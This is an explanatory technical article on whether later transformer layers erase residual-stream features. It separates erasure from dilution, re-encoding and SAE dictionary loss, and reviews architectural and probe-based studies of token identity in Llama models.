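# Erasure of residual stream features by later transformer layers

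## What it means for a feature to disappear from the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token's position, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream.

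In early layers, the residual stream holds simple properties of the input, such as which token is at each position. Some of these properties become hard to find in later layers. One hypothesis is that these layers delete them by detecting the old information and adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reported hints of this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and linked it to heavy demand for space in the stream. But a property can also become hard to find without being deleted, and telling these cases apart requires some detail about how the stream works.

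### The running sum

Each layer of a standard transformer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Let $h_{\ell-1}$ be the stream as it enters layer $\ell$. The layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_\ell)).$$

Norm is a rescaling step, explained below. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this recursion into a plain sum. With $a_k$ and $m_k$ for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $k$, it reads

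$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, its embedding. No step in this sum overwrites an old term or shrinks it. That is why Elhage and colleagues conclude that information, once added, persists unless another layer actively deletes it.

Layer 3's contribution remains in the sum, but layer 30 receives only the total and cannot pick out that contribution as a separate item. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this limitation as a loss of individual addressability.

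In a few recent models, the residual stream is not a plain sum of outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that combines earlier outputs using learned weights, recomputed for each token. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) repeatedly scales down the whole stream as outputs accumulate. In these models, a vector written to the stream can shrink even if no component has written anything to cancel it, so the reasoning that follows assumes the standard design.

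### What heads and neurons read and write

Here, a "component" is an attention head, an MLP block or a single MLP neuron. A component reads from the residual stream by applying a linear projection to it, and writes to the stream by adding a vector.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the normalized stream at position $j$, the attention weights $a_{ij}$ fix how much each position contributes, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head extracts and in which direction it writes the result. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. A property that vanishes at one position may therefore already have a copy at another. Each head also works through a narrow channel, often 64 or 128 dimensions wide, while the stream of a large model can have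 tens of thousands. So one head can cancel only a small part of what the stream holds. To cancel a vector at its own position, it must attend to that position, and $W_{OV}$ must turn the vector roughly into its negative.

MLP neurons work on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the output of an MLP block as a sum over neurons, each contributing

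$$g(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

The read vector $w_{\text{in}}$ detects a pattern in the stream. The function $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of $g$ sets how much of the write vector $w_{\text{out}}$ the neuron adds to the stream. If $w_{\text{out}}$ points opposite to $w_{\text{in}}$, the neuron subtracts the pattern it detects.

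### What normalization hides

Before every read, the network normalizes a copy of the stream. The stream itself stays as it was. The older method, layer normalization or LayerNorm, computes

$$\frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

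Normalization gives each component the direction of the stream without its length. If the whole stream doubles, the component's input stays practically the same. If everything except one written vector doubles, that vector makes up a smaller share of the input, even though it is still fully present in the sum. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes anything along the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, so a vector written there would stay in the stream indefinitely but no component could read it.

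Researchers, including Barez and colleagues, often leave normalization out of their equations because, for a fixed input, it amounts to a linear map plus a rescaling. This is harmless when checking whether a vector is still in the sum, but it hides any change in the vector's size in the next component's input.

### Features, superposition and latents

A feature is a property of the input or context that the model represents, such as "this token starts with S" or "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. When the property is present, the stream contains some amount of that direction, and a dot product with the direction estimates how much. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the related behaviour. They cite counterexamples to the assumption that features correspond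 to directions, so it is best treated as an approximation that often works.

A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent far more than $d$ features by using nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but represented more than two when each feature was rarely active. Representing more than two caused interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

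Interference between features can be mistaken for erasure. Suppose five feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A component that writes one unit of a feature two steps away from the original lowers the reading along the original direction by 0.81, since the cosine of 144 degrees is −0.81. The component can do this without reading the original feature. A drop in a feature's reading is therefore weak evidence of erasure until someone finds a component that reads the feature and writes in the opposite direction.

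Since nobody hands researchers a list of the feature directions, they try to learn one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that rebuilds a stream vector $h$ from a few entries:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

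$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

so the dictionary must rebuild $h$ accurately while keeping most latents at zero. A larger $\lambda$ favours sparsity over accuracy. These dictionaries are big. Gemma Scope, a public collection that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses, has about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of the small model Gemma-2-2B.

Many papers call latents "features", which can cause confusion about what it means for a feature to disappear. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a direction the SAE has learned. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) likewise defines a latent as belonging to the SAE, not to the data. A latent may match a feature closely, cover part of one, or match nothing the model uses.

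### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an early component writes $v = (3, 0)$ to signal that the token starts with S. The horizontal axis is the feature's direction. At some later layer the stream is $h$, and the projection ratio

$$\frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}$$

measures how much of the written vector is still there: 1 means all of it, 0 means none. The table follows $v$ through several possible histories. It uses RMSNorm without learned scales, because subtracting the mean would leave a two-dimensional vector with only one usable dimension.

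| Later writes | Stream | Projection ratio | Horizontal value after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0, 4), unrelated to S | (3, 4) | 1 | 0.85 |
| (0, 12), unrelated to S | (3, 12) | 1 | 0.34 |
| (0, 4), then (−3, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 3), in response to S | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |

Adding unrelated vectors leaves the horizontal part at 3, but it reduces what the next component receives, from 1.41 to 0.34 in the more extreme case. Only a write with a negative horizontal part can remove $v$ from the sum.

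The last two rows have the same values on the horizontal axis but describe different events. In the fourth row, the vertical value is 4 whether or not the token starts with S, so the information is lost. In the fifth, the vertical value is 3 for tokens that start with S and 0 for the rest, so the information has moved to the vertical axis.

Cancelling a vector exactly is also harder than the table suggests. Consider a ReLU neuron with read vector (1, 0) and write vector (−3.54, 0). On the stream (3, 4) it reads 0.85 and writes −3, which deletes the feature completely. On the stream (3, 12) it reads 0.34 and writes only −1.21, which leaves 1.79, or 60 percent of the original, even though the feature is equally strong and only the unrelated second component has changed. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, argue more generally that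 a component that receives only the normalized stream has to predict the scale to cancel a vector accurately, whereas drowning it out only requires larger writes. They expect cancellation to be easy where the scale is predictable, as at the first position of a text, which has no earlier tokens to attend to.

### Four meanings of "gone"

Researchers in this field often use probes, ablation, and activation patching. A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, trained to predict a property from a hidden state, which is the value of the stream at a given layer. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded, but not whether the model uses that information. Ablation removes a component's output, or one direction of the stream, to measure what changes. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another run, or with zero, to test a causal link.

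**Erasure**, or deletion, occurs when a later component reads a direction already written to the residual stream and cancels it by writing its negative. Researchers can identify erasure by a projection ratio that falls towards zero at a particular component and stays high when they ablate that component. The ablation matters because a component can also lower the ratio by accident, as in the earlier example of five directions on a circle.

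**Dilution** happens when a feature shrinks relative to the stream because the stream grows while the feature's part stays the same size. The projection ratio is then near 1, while the ratio of the written vector's length to the length of the whole stream falls.

Some dilution is close to inevitable in a plain sum, because addition tends to lengthen the stream unless the updates systematically oppose what is already there (*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, 2026). *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the stream grows rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, give the dilution of each layer's contribution as a reason to abandon the plain sum. In GPT2-XL, an older 48-layer model, Heimersheim and Turner measured growth of about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those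 36 layers the stream becomes nearly five times longer, so a vector added at layer 5 and left unchanged would have about a fifth of its initial relative size by layer 41. How much harder the feature becomes to read depends on what else is in the stream. If everything else were perpendicular to the feature, a probe could recover it as easily as before. Under superposition the other contents are not quite perpendicular, and their interference along the feature's direction can grow while the feature itself does not.

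**Re-encoding** means that the same information continues in a different direction or form. It can be detected when a probe trained on an earlier layer fails on the later stream but a new probe trained on the later stream succeeds. Re-encoding and erasure can occur together, as in the last row of the table, where one write cancels the old direction and fills a new one. Anyone claiming erasure should therefore specify whether they mean the direction or the information it carried. *ReSAE* (2026) accounts for simple forms of re-encoding by fitting an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from the stream at one chosen layer to the stream at the next, and treating whatever the map predicts as carried forward. This method would count a feature that had merely rotated as carried forward, but it could still miss a nonlinear change of form.

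In **loss from the dictionary only**, the model still represents the feature, but the SAE no longer captures it. A probe on the actual stream reveals this if it detects the property on inputs where the expected latent is inactive. The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the feature may be in the error term, the difference between the true stream and the SAE's output. Another latent may also have taken over the direction, as when the latent for the word "short" also carries "starts with S", which *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls absorption. Or the later dictionary may just contain different latents. Barez and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their latents. When each layer has its own dictionary, some latents will therefore lack a counterpart one layer later even if the model has deleted nothing.

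## Reasons a transformer might clear old features, and reasons it might not need to

Training adjusts a transformer's weights only to improve its predictions. A component that cancels old vectors takes up weights that could be used for something else, so training should produce one only if the old vectors make predictions worse. They could do so by taking up room that later layers need or by distorting the output. Even then, later layers could instead leave the old vectors in place and write larger new ones.

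### The shortage of room

Some transformer components seem to do "memory management", clearing residual stream dimensions that earlier layers have filled. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this may be because so many neurons must communicate through the stream's limited number of dimensions, its bandwidth. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 such blocks have written to the stream, so it carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Another 100 times as many have yet to read from it.

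Elhage and colleagues described two patterns in the weights as hints that transformers clear old features. Some neurons have a write vector that points almost opposite to their read vector. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$, so they write certain directions back with the sign flipped. They added that such components might delete information only in some contexts, as part of a specific computation rather than to clear old features in general.

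The count probably overstates the demand for dimensions. An inactive neuron writes nothing, and superposition lets many features share a few dimensions as long as few are active together. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that in some early layers of the language model OPT-66B, more than 70 percent of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of text. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions in large models, so clearing the current token's identity, the standard example of an erased feature, might free little space.

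Image generation provides better evidence of a real shortage. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, studied networks that turn noise into images. Such a network can learn to output either the clean image or the "velocity", which is the clean image minus the noise. To output the velocity, it must carry details of the noise through every layer. On large image patches, velocity prediction failed, scoring 140 on FID, an error measure for generated images, while clean-image prediction worked and scored 10. Velocity prediction succeeded when they made the stream four times wider, which took almost no extra computation.

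Bandwidth can limit a transformer, but the velocity network had to keep the noise information, and more bandwidth helped it do so. The clean-image network did not need the noise and mostly filtered it out at the first step, before it entered the residual stream. A language model can do less of this filtering because its early layers need the identity of the token they are processing.

### A construction that erases exactly

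A transformer can in principle erase a stored vector, whether or not trained transformers learn to do so. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) needed this for a proof in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* about looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. The block reads from the same dimensions on every pass, so anything left over from the previous pass would corrupt the next calculation.

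They store a number $z$ as the vector $(z, 1, -z, -1)$, rescaled to a fixed length. Its entries sum to zero and its length is known in advance, so normalization changes it only by a constant factor, which the weights can undo. An MLP block then reads the vector and writes its negative, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = -x.$$

If another component writes a new value to the same dimensions in parallel, the result is an overwrite. To erase a vector of unknown length, Merrill and Sabharwal instead have the next layer repeat the calculation that produced the vector, with all signs flipped. This works only while the original inputs are still in the stream.

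The proof depends on each block having a learned mask, which ordinary transformers lack. The mask selects which dimensions the block reads before normalization, so unrelated contents of the residual stream cannot affect the scale. Without it, the block would cancel too little whenever those contents grew, like the ReLU neuron in the earlier two-dimensional example.

Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights in their construction by hand, so it shows that erasure is possible, but not whether training produces it. Erasure is also especially useful in looped models, which reuse the same weights on each pass. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and can learn to ignore dimensions that hold old results.

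### Leftovers in the output

A model with plenty of spare dimensions could still benefit from clearing old features. To predict the next token, a language model multiplies the final normalized stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Leaving out the normalization,

$$\text{logits} = W_U h_0 + W_U \sum_{k} (a_k + m_k),$$

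The first term depends on the current token alone, whatever the context.

Many models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In such a model, the first term adds $h_0 \cdot h_0$, the squared length of the current token's embedding, to that token's logit. This is usually larger than the dot product of $h_0$ with any other token's embedding, so the term pushes the model towards repeating the token it has just read, which is rarely the right continuation.

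Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, call this input-output leakage. They decoded the hidden states of the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B by matching each state to the nearest token embeddings. The match shifted from the input token to the next token at around layer 17. They also trained 150-million-parameter models with a gate that could learn where to shrink the incoming stream before a layer added its output. The learned gate shrank the stream at the last layer, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on four text datasets.

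That only loosely fits the idea that leftover features do harm near the output. The gate shrinks everything in the stream, not just the old token. And when Lys and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, shrinking the stream worked better at the first layer than at the last, which leakage does not explain.

The leftover is also not always harmful. Elhage and colleagues noted that the direct term can encode useful word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* traces a helpful and a harmful effect of the same token in a one-layer transformer. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the last token it has read is "IN" and the correct next token is "E". The direct path from "IN" raises the logit of "E", but it raises the logit of "utions" even more, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

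The model still gets the answer right because its other paths lower the score of "utions" enough that the error hardly affects the output probabilities. A wrong token's total score only has to end up low, which can happen without any component detecting "IN" and writing its negative. When a leftover feature is harmful, training pushes the model to correct the output, and erasing the feature is just one way to do that.

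### Drowning out instead of deleting

Heimersheim and Turner accept that a model may need to make room for new information, but they doubt that it does so mainly by cancelling old features, because components receive only the normalized stream. Later layers can instead write larger vectors, which reduces the relative size of the old ones. If the stream's norm grew by 4.5 percent per layer across all 48 layers of GPT2-XL, an untouched vector would end at $1.045^{-48}$, or about 12 percent, of its initial relative size.

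If every layer added a vector of the same length, perpendicular to everything before it, the norm of the residual stream would still grow with the square root of depth, or about 2.9 times between layers 5 and 41. In GPT2-XL, it grows nearly fivefold. Heimersheim and Turner traced part of that growth to the weights. When they fed random vectors of equal length into the MLP blocks, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 grew with depth at the same rate as in normal use, which shows that later layers have learned to write longer vectors. Heimersheim and Turner acknowledge that their explanation for why is a guess.

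Dilution may instead be a side effect of how deeper layers keep their influence. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes these layers as having to produce larger outputs to affect a stream that is already long. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that longer outputs require larger weights, which the usual training penalty on weight size discourages. Dilution also shrinks every old vector at the same rate, so if a later layer needs an early feature at full strength, some component has to amplify it along the way.

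The argument that cancelling is hard is also limited, because partial cancellation could still be useful despite noticeable errors. Suppose a neuron has learned to cancel a feature exactly when the stream has its average length. On a token where the stream is 20 percent longer, the neuron's input is proportionally smaller, so it removes 83 percent of the feature. Where the stream is 20 percent shorter, it overshoots by 25 percent.

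Some models must in fact cancel something. Heimersheim and Turner were surprised to find that the stream gets shorter in parts of several models from the research group EleutherAI. For a stream $h$ and a new write $\delta$,

$$\lVert h + \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\,h \cdot \delta + \lVert \delta \rVert^2,$$

so the length can fall only if $\delta$ points partly against what is already there. They suggested that these models predict the scale well enough to delete some of the stream's contents.

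Newer designs may need neither remedy. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) discusses Kimi K3, a 93-layer model in which each layer reads a weighted mix of at most nine earlier sources. A layer can ignore an old source by giving it a small weight.

### Useless information that stays

All these accounts assume that keeping old features in the residual stream has a downside. In a toy experiment, one researcher tested whether a small transformer drops information that is no longer useful. The training sequences came from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unseen state determines which tokens are likely. A random "coin" influenced that state for part of each sequence and then stopped mattering.

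The researcher expected the model to discard the coin's value once the coin stopped mattering, but the value remained in the residual stream long afterwards. Ablating its direction at that stage made no difference to the predictions, whereas ablating it while the coin still mattered sharply raised the loss.

Narrowing the stream did not change this. The researcher attributes this to attention, which can recover the coin's value from earlier tokens, so a narrow stream does not make the model lose it. Narrower models lost information only when the sequences contained many coins, and they lost the oldest coins first. This gives the bandwidth hypothesis some support, but only when competition for space is heavy.

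But the result is about positions in a text, and the erasure hypothesis is about layers. If the coin's value is missing at a late position, attention may never have copied it there, so its absence doesn't mean that a component cancelled it.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies two-layer transformers that sort numbers. Once the first MLP block had read the first attention block's output, that output carried no further information relevant to the answer, so clearing it would not have helped. In a few of the trained models, the output layer still depended on the first MLP block's output, so clearing that would have harmed those models.

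### Building overwriting into the residual connection

If ordinary layers find it hard to cancel old contents, a design that makes cancelling easy should help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, replaced the plain addition after each attention or MLP block with

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \beta\,(v - k \cdot x_\ell)\,k.$$

Here $k$ is the direction of the block's output, scaled to length 1. The dot product $k \cdot x_\ell$ measures how much of that direction the stream already contains, and $v$ is a target amount. The gate $\beta$, between 0 and 2, sets how far to move towards the target. The model computes $v$ and $\beta$ separately for each token. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta = 1$ $v$ replaces the old amount.

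With $k = (1, 0)$, $v = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the rule changes the stream $(3, 4)$ to $(1, 4)$ and the stream $(3, 12)$ to $(1, 12)$. Both overwrites are exact because the rule measures the old amount on the stream itself, not on a normalized copy.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 124 million and 354 million parameters on 49 billion tokens. Some had an ordinary residual stream, and others had one four times as large, with attention and MLP blocks of the same width. To isolate the effect of erasing, they also trained small models without the term $-\beta(k \cdot x_\ell)k$, which could write to the stream but not erase from it. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

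| Model | 124M parameters | 354M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.8543 | 2.6053 |
| Overwriting, ordinary stream | 2.8482 | 2.6039 |
| Same, without erasing | 2.8608 | not reported |
| Overwriting, fourfold stream | 2.8329 | 2.5758 |
| Same, without erasing | 2.8406 | not reported |

Erasing clearly helps within this design, since removing it raises the loss at both stream sizes. Compared with an ordinary transformer, though, overwriting with a stream of ordinary size lowered the loss by only 0.0061 in the small model and 0.0014 in the larger one. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, so the larger model's difference could easily be chance. Overwriting also slowed the small model's training by about 12 percent. Enlarging the stream lowered the loss more, which suggests that the ordinary stream was short of room, although those models also had other additions.

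The models without erasing also don't represent ordinary transformers well. In this design $v$ stays below 4 and $\beta$ below 2, so with a stream of ordinary size, a block that cannot erase writes a vector of length 8 at most. An ordinary block has no such limit and can outweigh old contents with a longer write. Some of the benefit of erasing may arise because blocks in this design can't do that.

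These results don't show that ordinary transformers erase features. Zhang and colleagues built erasure into their architecture and set the gate near 1 at the start of training, so every block began by overwriting. A block removes whatever lies along the direction it is about to write, whether or not later layers still use it. The gain was small at ordinary stream size, perhaps because ordinary layers already cancel old features well enough, or because the leftovers do little harm.

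Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tried a more thorough separation, with one stream that layers can erase and a second, protected stream that alone determines the output. If old contents seriously interfered with the output, the split should help. Models with 160 million and 290 million parameters predicted about as well as standard ones. This is only weak evidence against a benefit, because Vemula was studying something else and set out to compare models at matched loss.

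### What each account predicts

The accounts can all be true of the same model, but they make different predictions about a feature that later layers no longer use.

| Account | When it fades | What fades | Effect of widening only the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of room | Soon after its last use, at any depth | Unused features, whether or not they affect the output | Less erasure |
| Interference with the output | Any time before the output, with no need to act early | Only the parts that raise the wrong logits | Little change |
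| Dilution | Gradually, across all layers | Every old vector, at the same rate | No direct effect |

Timing alone will rarely show why a model clears a feature. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that neurons which lower the logits of particular tokens are densest in the last few layers. That fits the output account, but these neurons may only be adjusting the model's confidence. Early cancellation is more informative. In the small model GELU-4L, for instance, heads in the third of four layers cancel what a head in the first layer wrote. Dilution cannot explain that, and the output account doesn't explain why it happens before the last layer. Even so, a shortage of room in the residual stream would be a convincing explanation only if later components reused the cleared direction.

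Whether features are cleared selectively is easier to test. If old features are only diluted, the projection ratio of every old vector stays near 1, and adjacent layers should cancel each other no more often than chance overlap would produce. The output account predicts that a leftover feature such as "Barack" keeps the part that favours "Obama" and loses the part that favours repeating "Barack". If features are cleared to make room, there is no reason to treat the two parts differently once no later layer reads them.

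Comparing small and large standard transformers reveals little about crowding, because each MLP block has four neurons per stream dimension at any width. Testing the effect of width requires a design that widens only the stream, as the fourfold streams above do. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) describes another such design, which keeps a wide stream between blocks and narrow ones inside them. That design also normalizes the wide stream after each block, so anyone measuring erasure there would first have to correct for the rescaling.

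## Recovering token identity from later layers

The identity of the current token is the easiest feature to test for erasure, because the researcher knows which token the model read and can try to recover it from the residual stream at any later layer.

Linear probes recover the token easily in early layers and less well in later ones, and at the ends of many words they fail to recover it after only a few layers. Yet a 2025 theorem shows that a transformer's hidden states almost always determine its entire input, and algorithms can reconstruct a prompt exactly from the last layer. These findings are compatible because a state can determine a token without containing it in a form that a linear probe or a later layer can read.

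### Early signs that inputs fade

The simplest test, the logit lens, needs no training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of a model, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final state, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the input token almost never ranks first after the first layer. The top tokens are instead guesses about the next token, or sometimes nonsense.

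The input token still often ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, and some tokens stay much higher. One of these was "plasma", in a text that used the same phrase twice. The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, although it ranked first only in the last few layers.

The logit lens applies the same matrix at every layer, so it can't tell whether the model has erased a token's identity or re-encoded it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that features may take different forms at different layers and reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

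Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had earlier avoided this problem in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* by estimating how much information, in whatever form, a state carries about the input token. They trained the same small transformer on different tasks. They then collected 5 million hidden states for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and measured how well the cluster predicted the token. This information fell steadily with depth in a model that predicts the next token. In a model that fills in masked words, it fell at first but recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to output the current token.

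Voita and colleagues concluded that the masked model had recovered the token's identity from other tokens in the context. But the clusters show only roughly where a state lies. A little information about the token could have survived in the middle layers without changing the state's cluster, and the top layers could then have amplified it.

### Probes at the ends of words

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained separate linear probes for each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Because each layer had its own probes, a token should have stayed readable if only its direction had changed between layers. Both models have 32 layers, and their vocabularies contain about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens respectively. Each probe used the hidden state at position $t$ to predict the token at position $t+i$, for a value of $i$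 from −3 to +1. The probe for $i = 0$ predicts the current token, and the probe for $i = -1$ predicts the previous one, which attention may have copied in. The probes were trained on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

On unseen text from the Pile, the probes' accuracy for current and previous tokens in Llama-2-7b fell gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose. The fall is consistent with the decline in the 2019 study.

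The pattern was much sharper in CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. Probe accuracy for the current and preceding tokens collapsed in early layers at the last token of the subject's name, but not at other tokens. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon can't recover either "Wars" or "Star" from the state at "Wars".

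The same collapse appeared at the last tokens of names and multi-token words in Wikipedia articles. It was much weaker, or absent, at the first and middle tokens of a name. When a subject was a single token, the probes still identified the token before it nearly 100 percent of the time. The collapse therefore seems to depend on the model joining several tokens into a unit.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that early layers overwrite the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. Sequences from names and from other text were about equally rare in the probes' training data, which counts against another explanation they considered, that the probes had seen too few names. If the probes were generally weak on names, they should also have done worse on first and middle tokens.

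Even with these controls, the probes may have missed token information that was still present in the hidden states. A hidden state in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 entries, so a probe for 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights. The training data contained only about 13 examples per vocabulary token on average, and about 3 for Llama-3-8b. Each probe was also used for every kind of position at its layer. If a model encodes a token differently at the end of a word, a probe trained mostly on other positions could miss it. Training probes only on the last tokens of words, with far more data, would test this.

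Even if the tokens do become unreadable, the probes do not show how. Dilution that affects all positions equally would not produce a sharp drop only at word endings. But a layer could add a large word vector there, which would shrink the token's share of the residual stream without cancelling anything. Distinguishing this from erasure would require measuring the projection ratio of the token's original vector.

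### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues then tried to use the effect in reverse, to find out which sequences of tokens a model treats as units. Let $\delta(t, i)$ be the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probes at position $t$ give to the true token at position $t+i$. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \big[\,w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big]}{2n+1},$$

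where $w(t,i)$ is 1 if position $t+i$ lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. The score is high when the last token stops revealing itself and the sequence stops revealing its own earlier tokens. Losing information about tokens before the sequence lowers the score, since that suggests that the real unit started earlier.

For a two-token sequence, the numerator has five terms. The drops in information about the last token and its predecessor, both measured at the last token, are added, and three drops for tokens before the sequence are subtracted. If the two added drops are 0.9 each and the other three are zero, the score is $1.8/5 = 0.36$.

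The name "erasure score" is also a little misleading, because a sequence's score can rise when the tokens before it become easier to read between layers 1 and 9. Erasure inside a two-token sequence can contribute at most $2/5 = 0.4$ to the score. The word "storm", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer had split into two tokens, scored 0.716, the second-highest result on text from the Pile. At least 44 percent of that score must have come from the preceding tokens.

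To build a vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence in 500 Wikipedia articles, split each article into the highest-scoring non-overlapping segments, and kept multi-token segments that occurred more than once. For Llama-2-7b, this gave about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9 percent were multi-token words or names. The method recovered only 1.6 percent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or names, and recall was 0.1 percent or less.

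The low recall limits the score's usefulness for detecting words. It is less informative about the average effect, because a probe's accuracy can fall at most word endings even if the segmentation does not select all of those words. The results for Llama-3-8b are harder to interpret. Its larger vocabulary covers more words with a single token, and many of its top sequences were longer phrases such as "gold medalists", but others were fragments with no obvious meaning. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent list of a model's units to check the results against.

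### A word in place of its pieces

If a word's representation replaces its tokens, that representation should be detectable at the last token. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found it in four models in *From Tokens to Words*. They took words that are normally one token, split them into pieces (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and compared the state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. In Llama-2-7b, the nearest embedding at layer 15 was the whole word's in more than 80 percent of cases.

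Words that always span several tokens have no embedding of their own, so Kaplan and colleagues used the model itself to decode them. They inserted the hidden state from a word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out all the original tokens in 64 percent of cases. The rate declined in later layers, and 22.6 percent of the words did not come out correctly from any layer.

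The model can therefore recover tokens at depths where the linear probes were already becoming less accurate. But it may be inferring the tokens from the word they form. If a state represents only "unhappiness", with no trace of the original tokens, a model that knows how its tokenizer usually splits that word can still work them out. A linear probe can benefit from the same kind of inference when a token is associated with a particular meaning, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the token's original vector is still in the stream.

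Artificial splits avoid this problem, since you can't tell from the word "cats" whether the model read it as one token or as "ca" and "ts". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compares such splits with the single-token versions at layer 30 of Llama-2-7b. In the successful half of the test pairs, the two states had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so most of the state reflects the word rather than how it was split. But a cosine of 0.95 still leaves a perpendicular part about 31 percent as long as the whole state, which is plenty of room for information about the original pieces.

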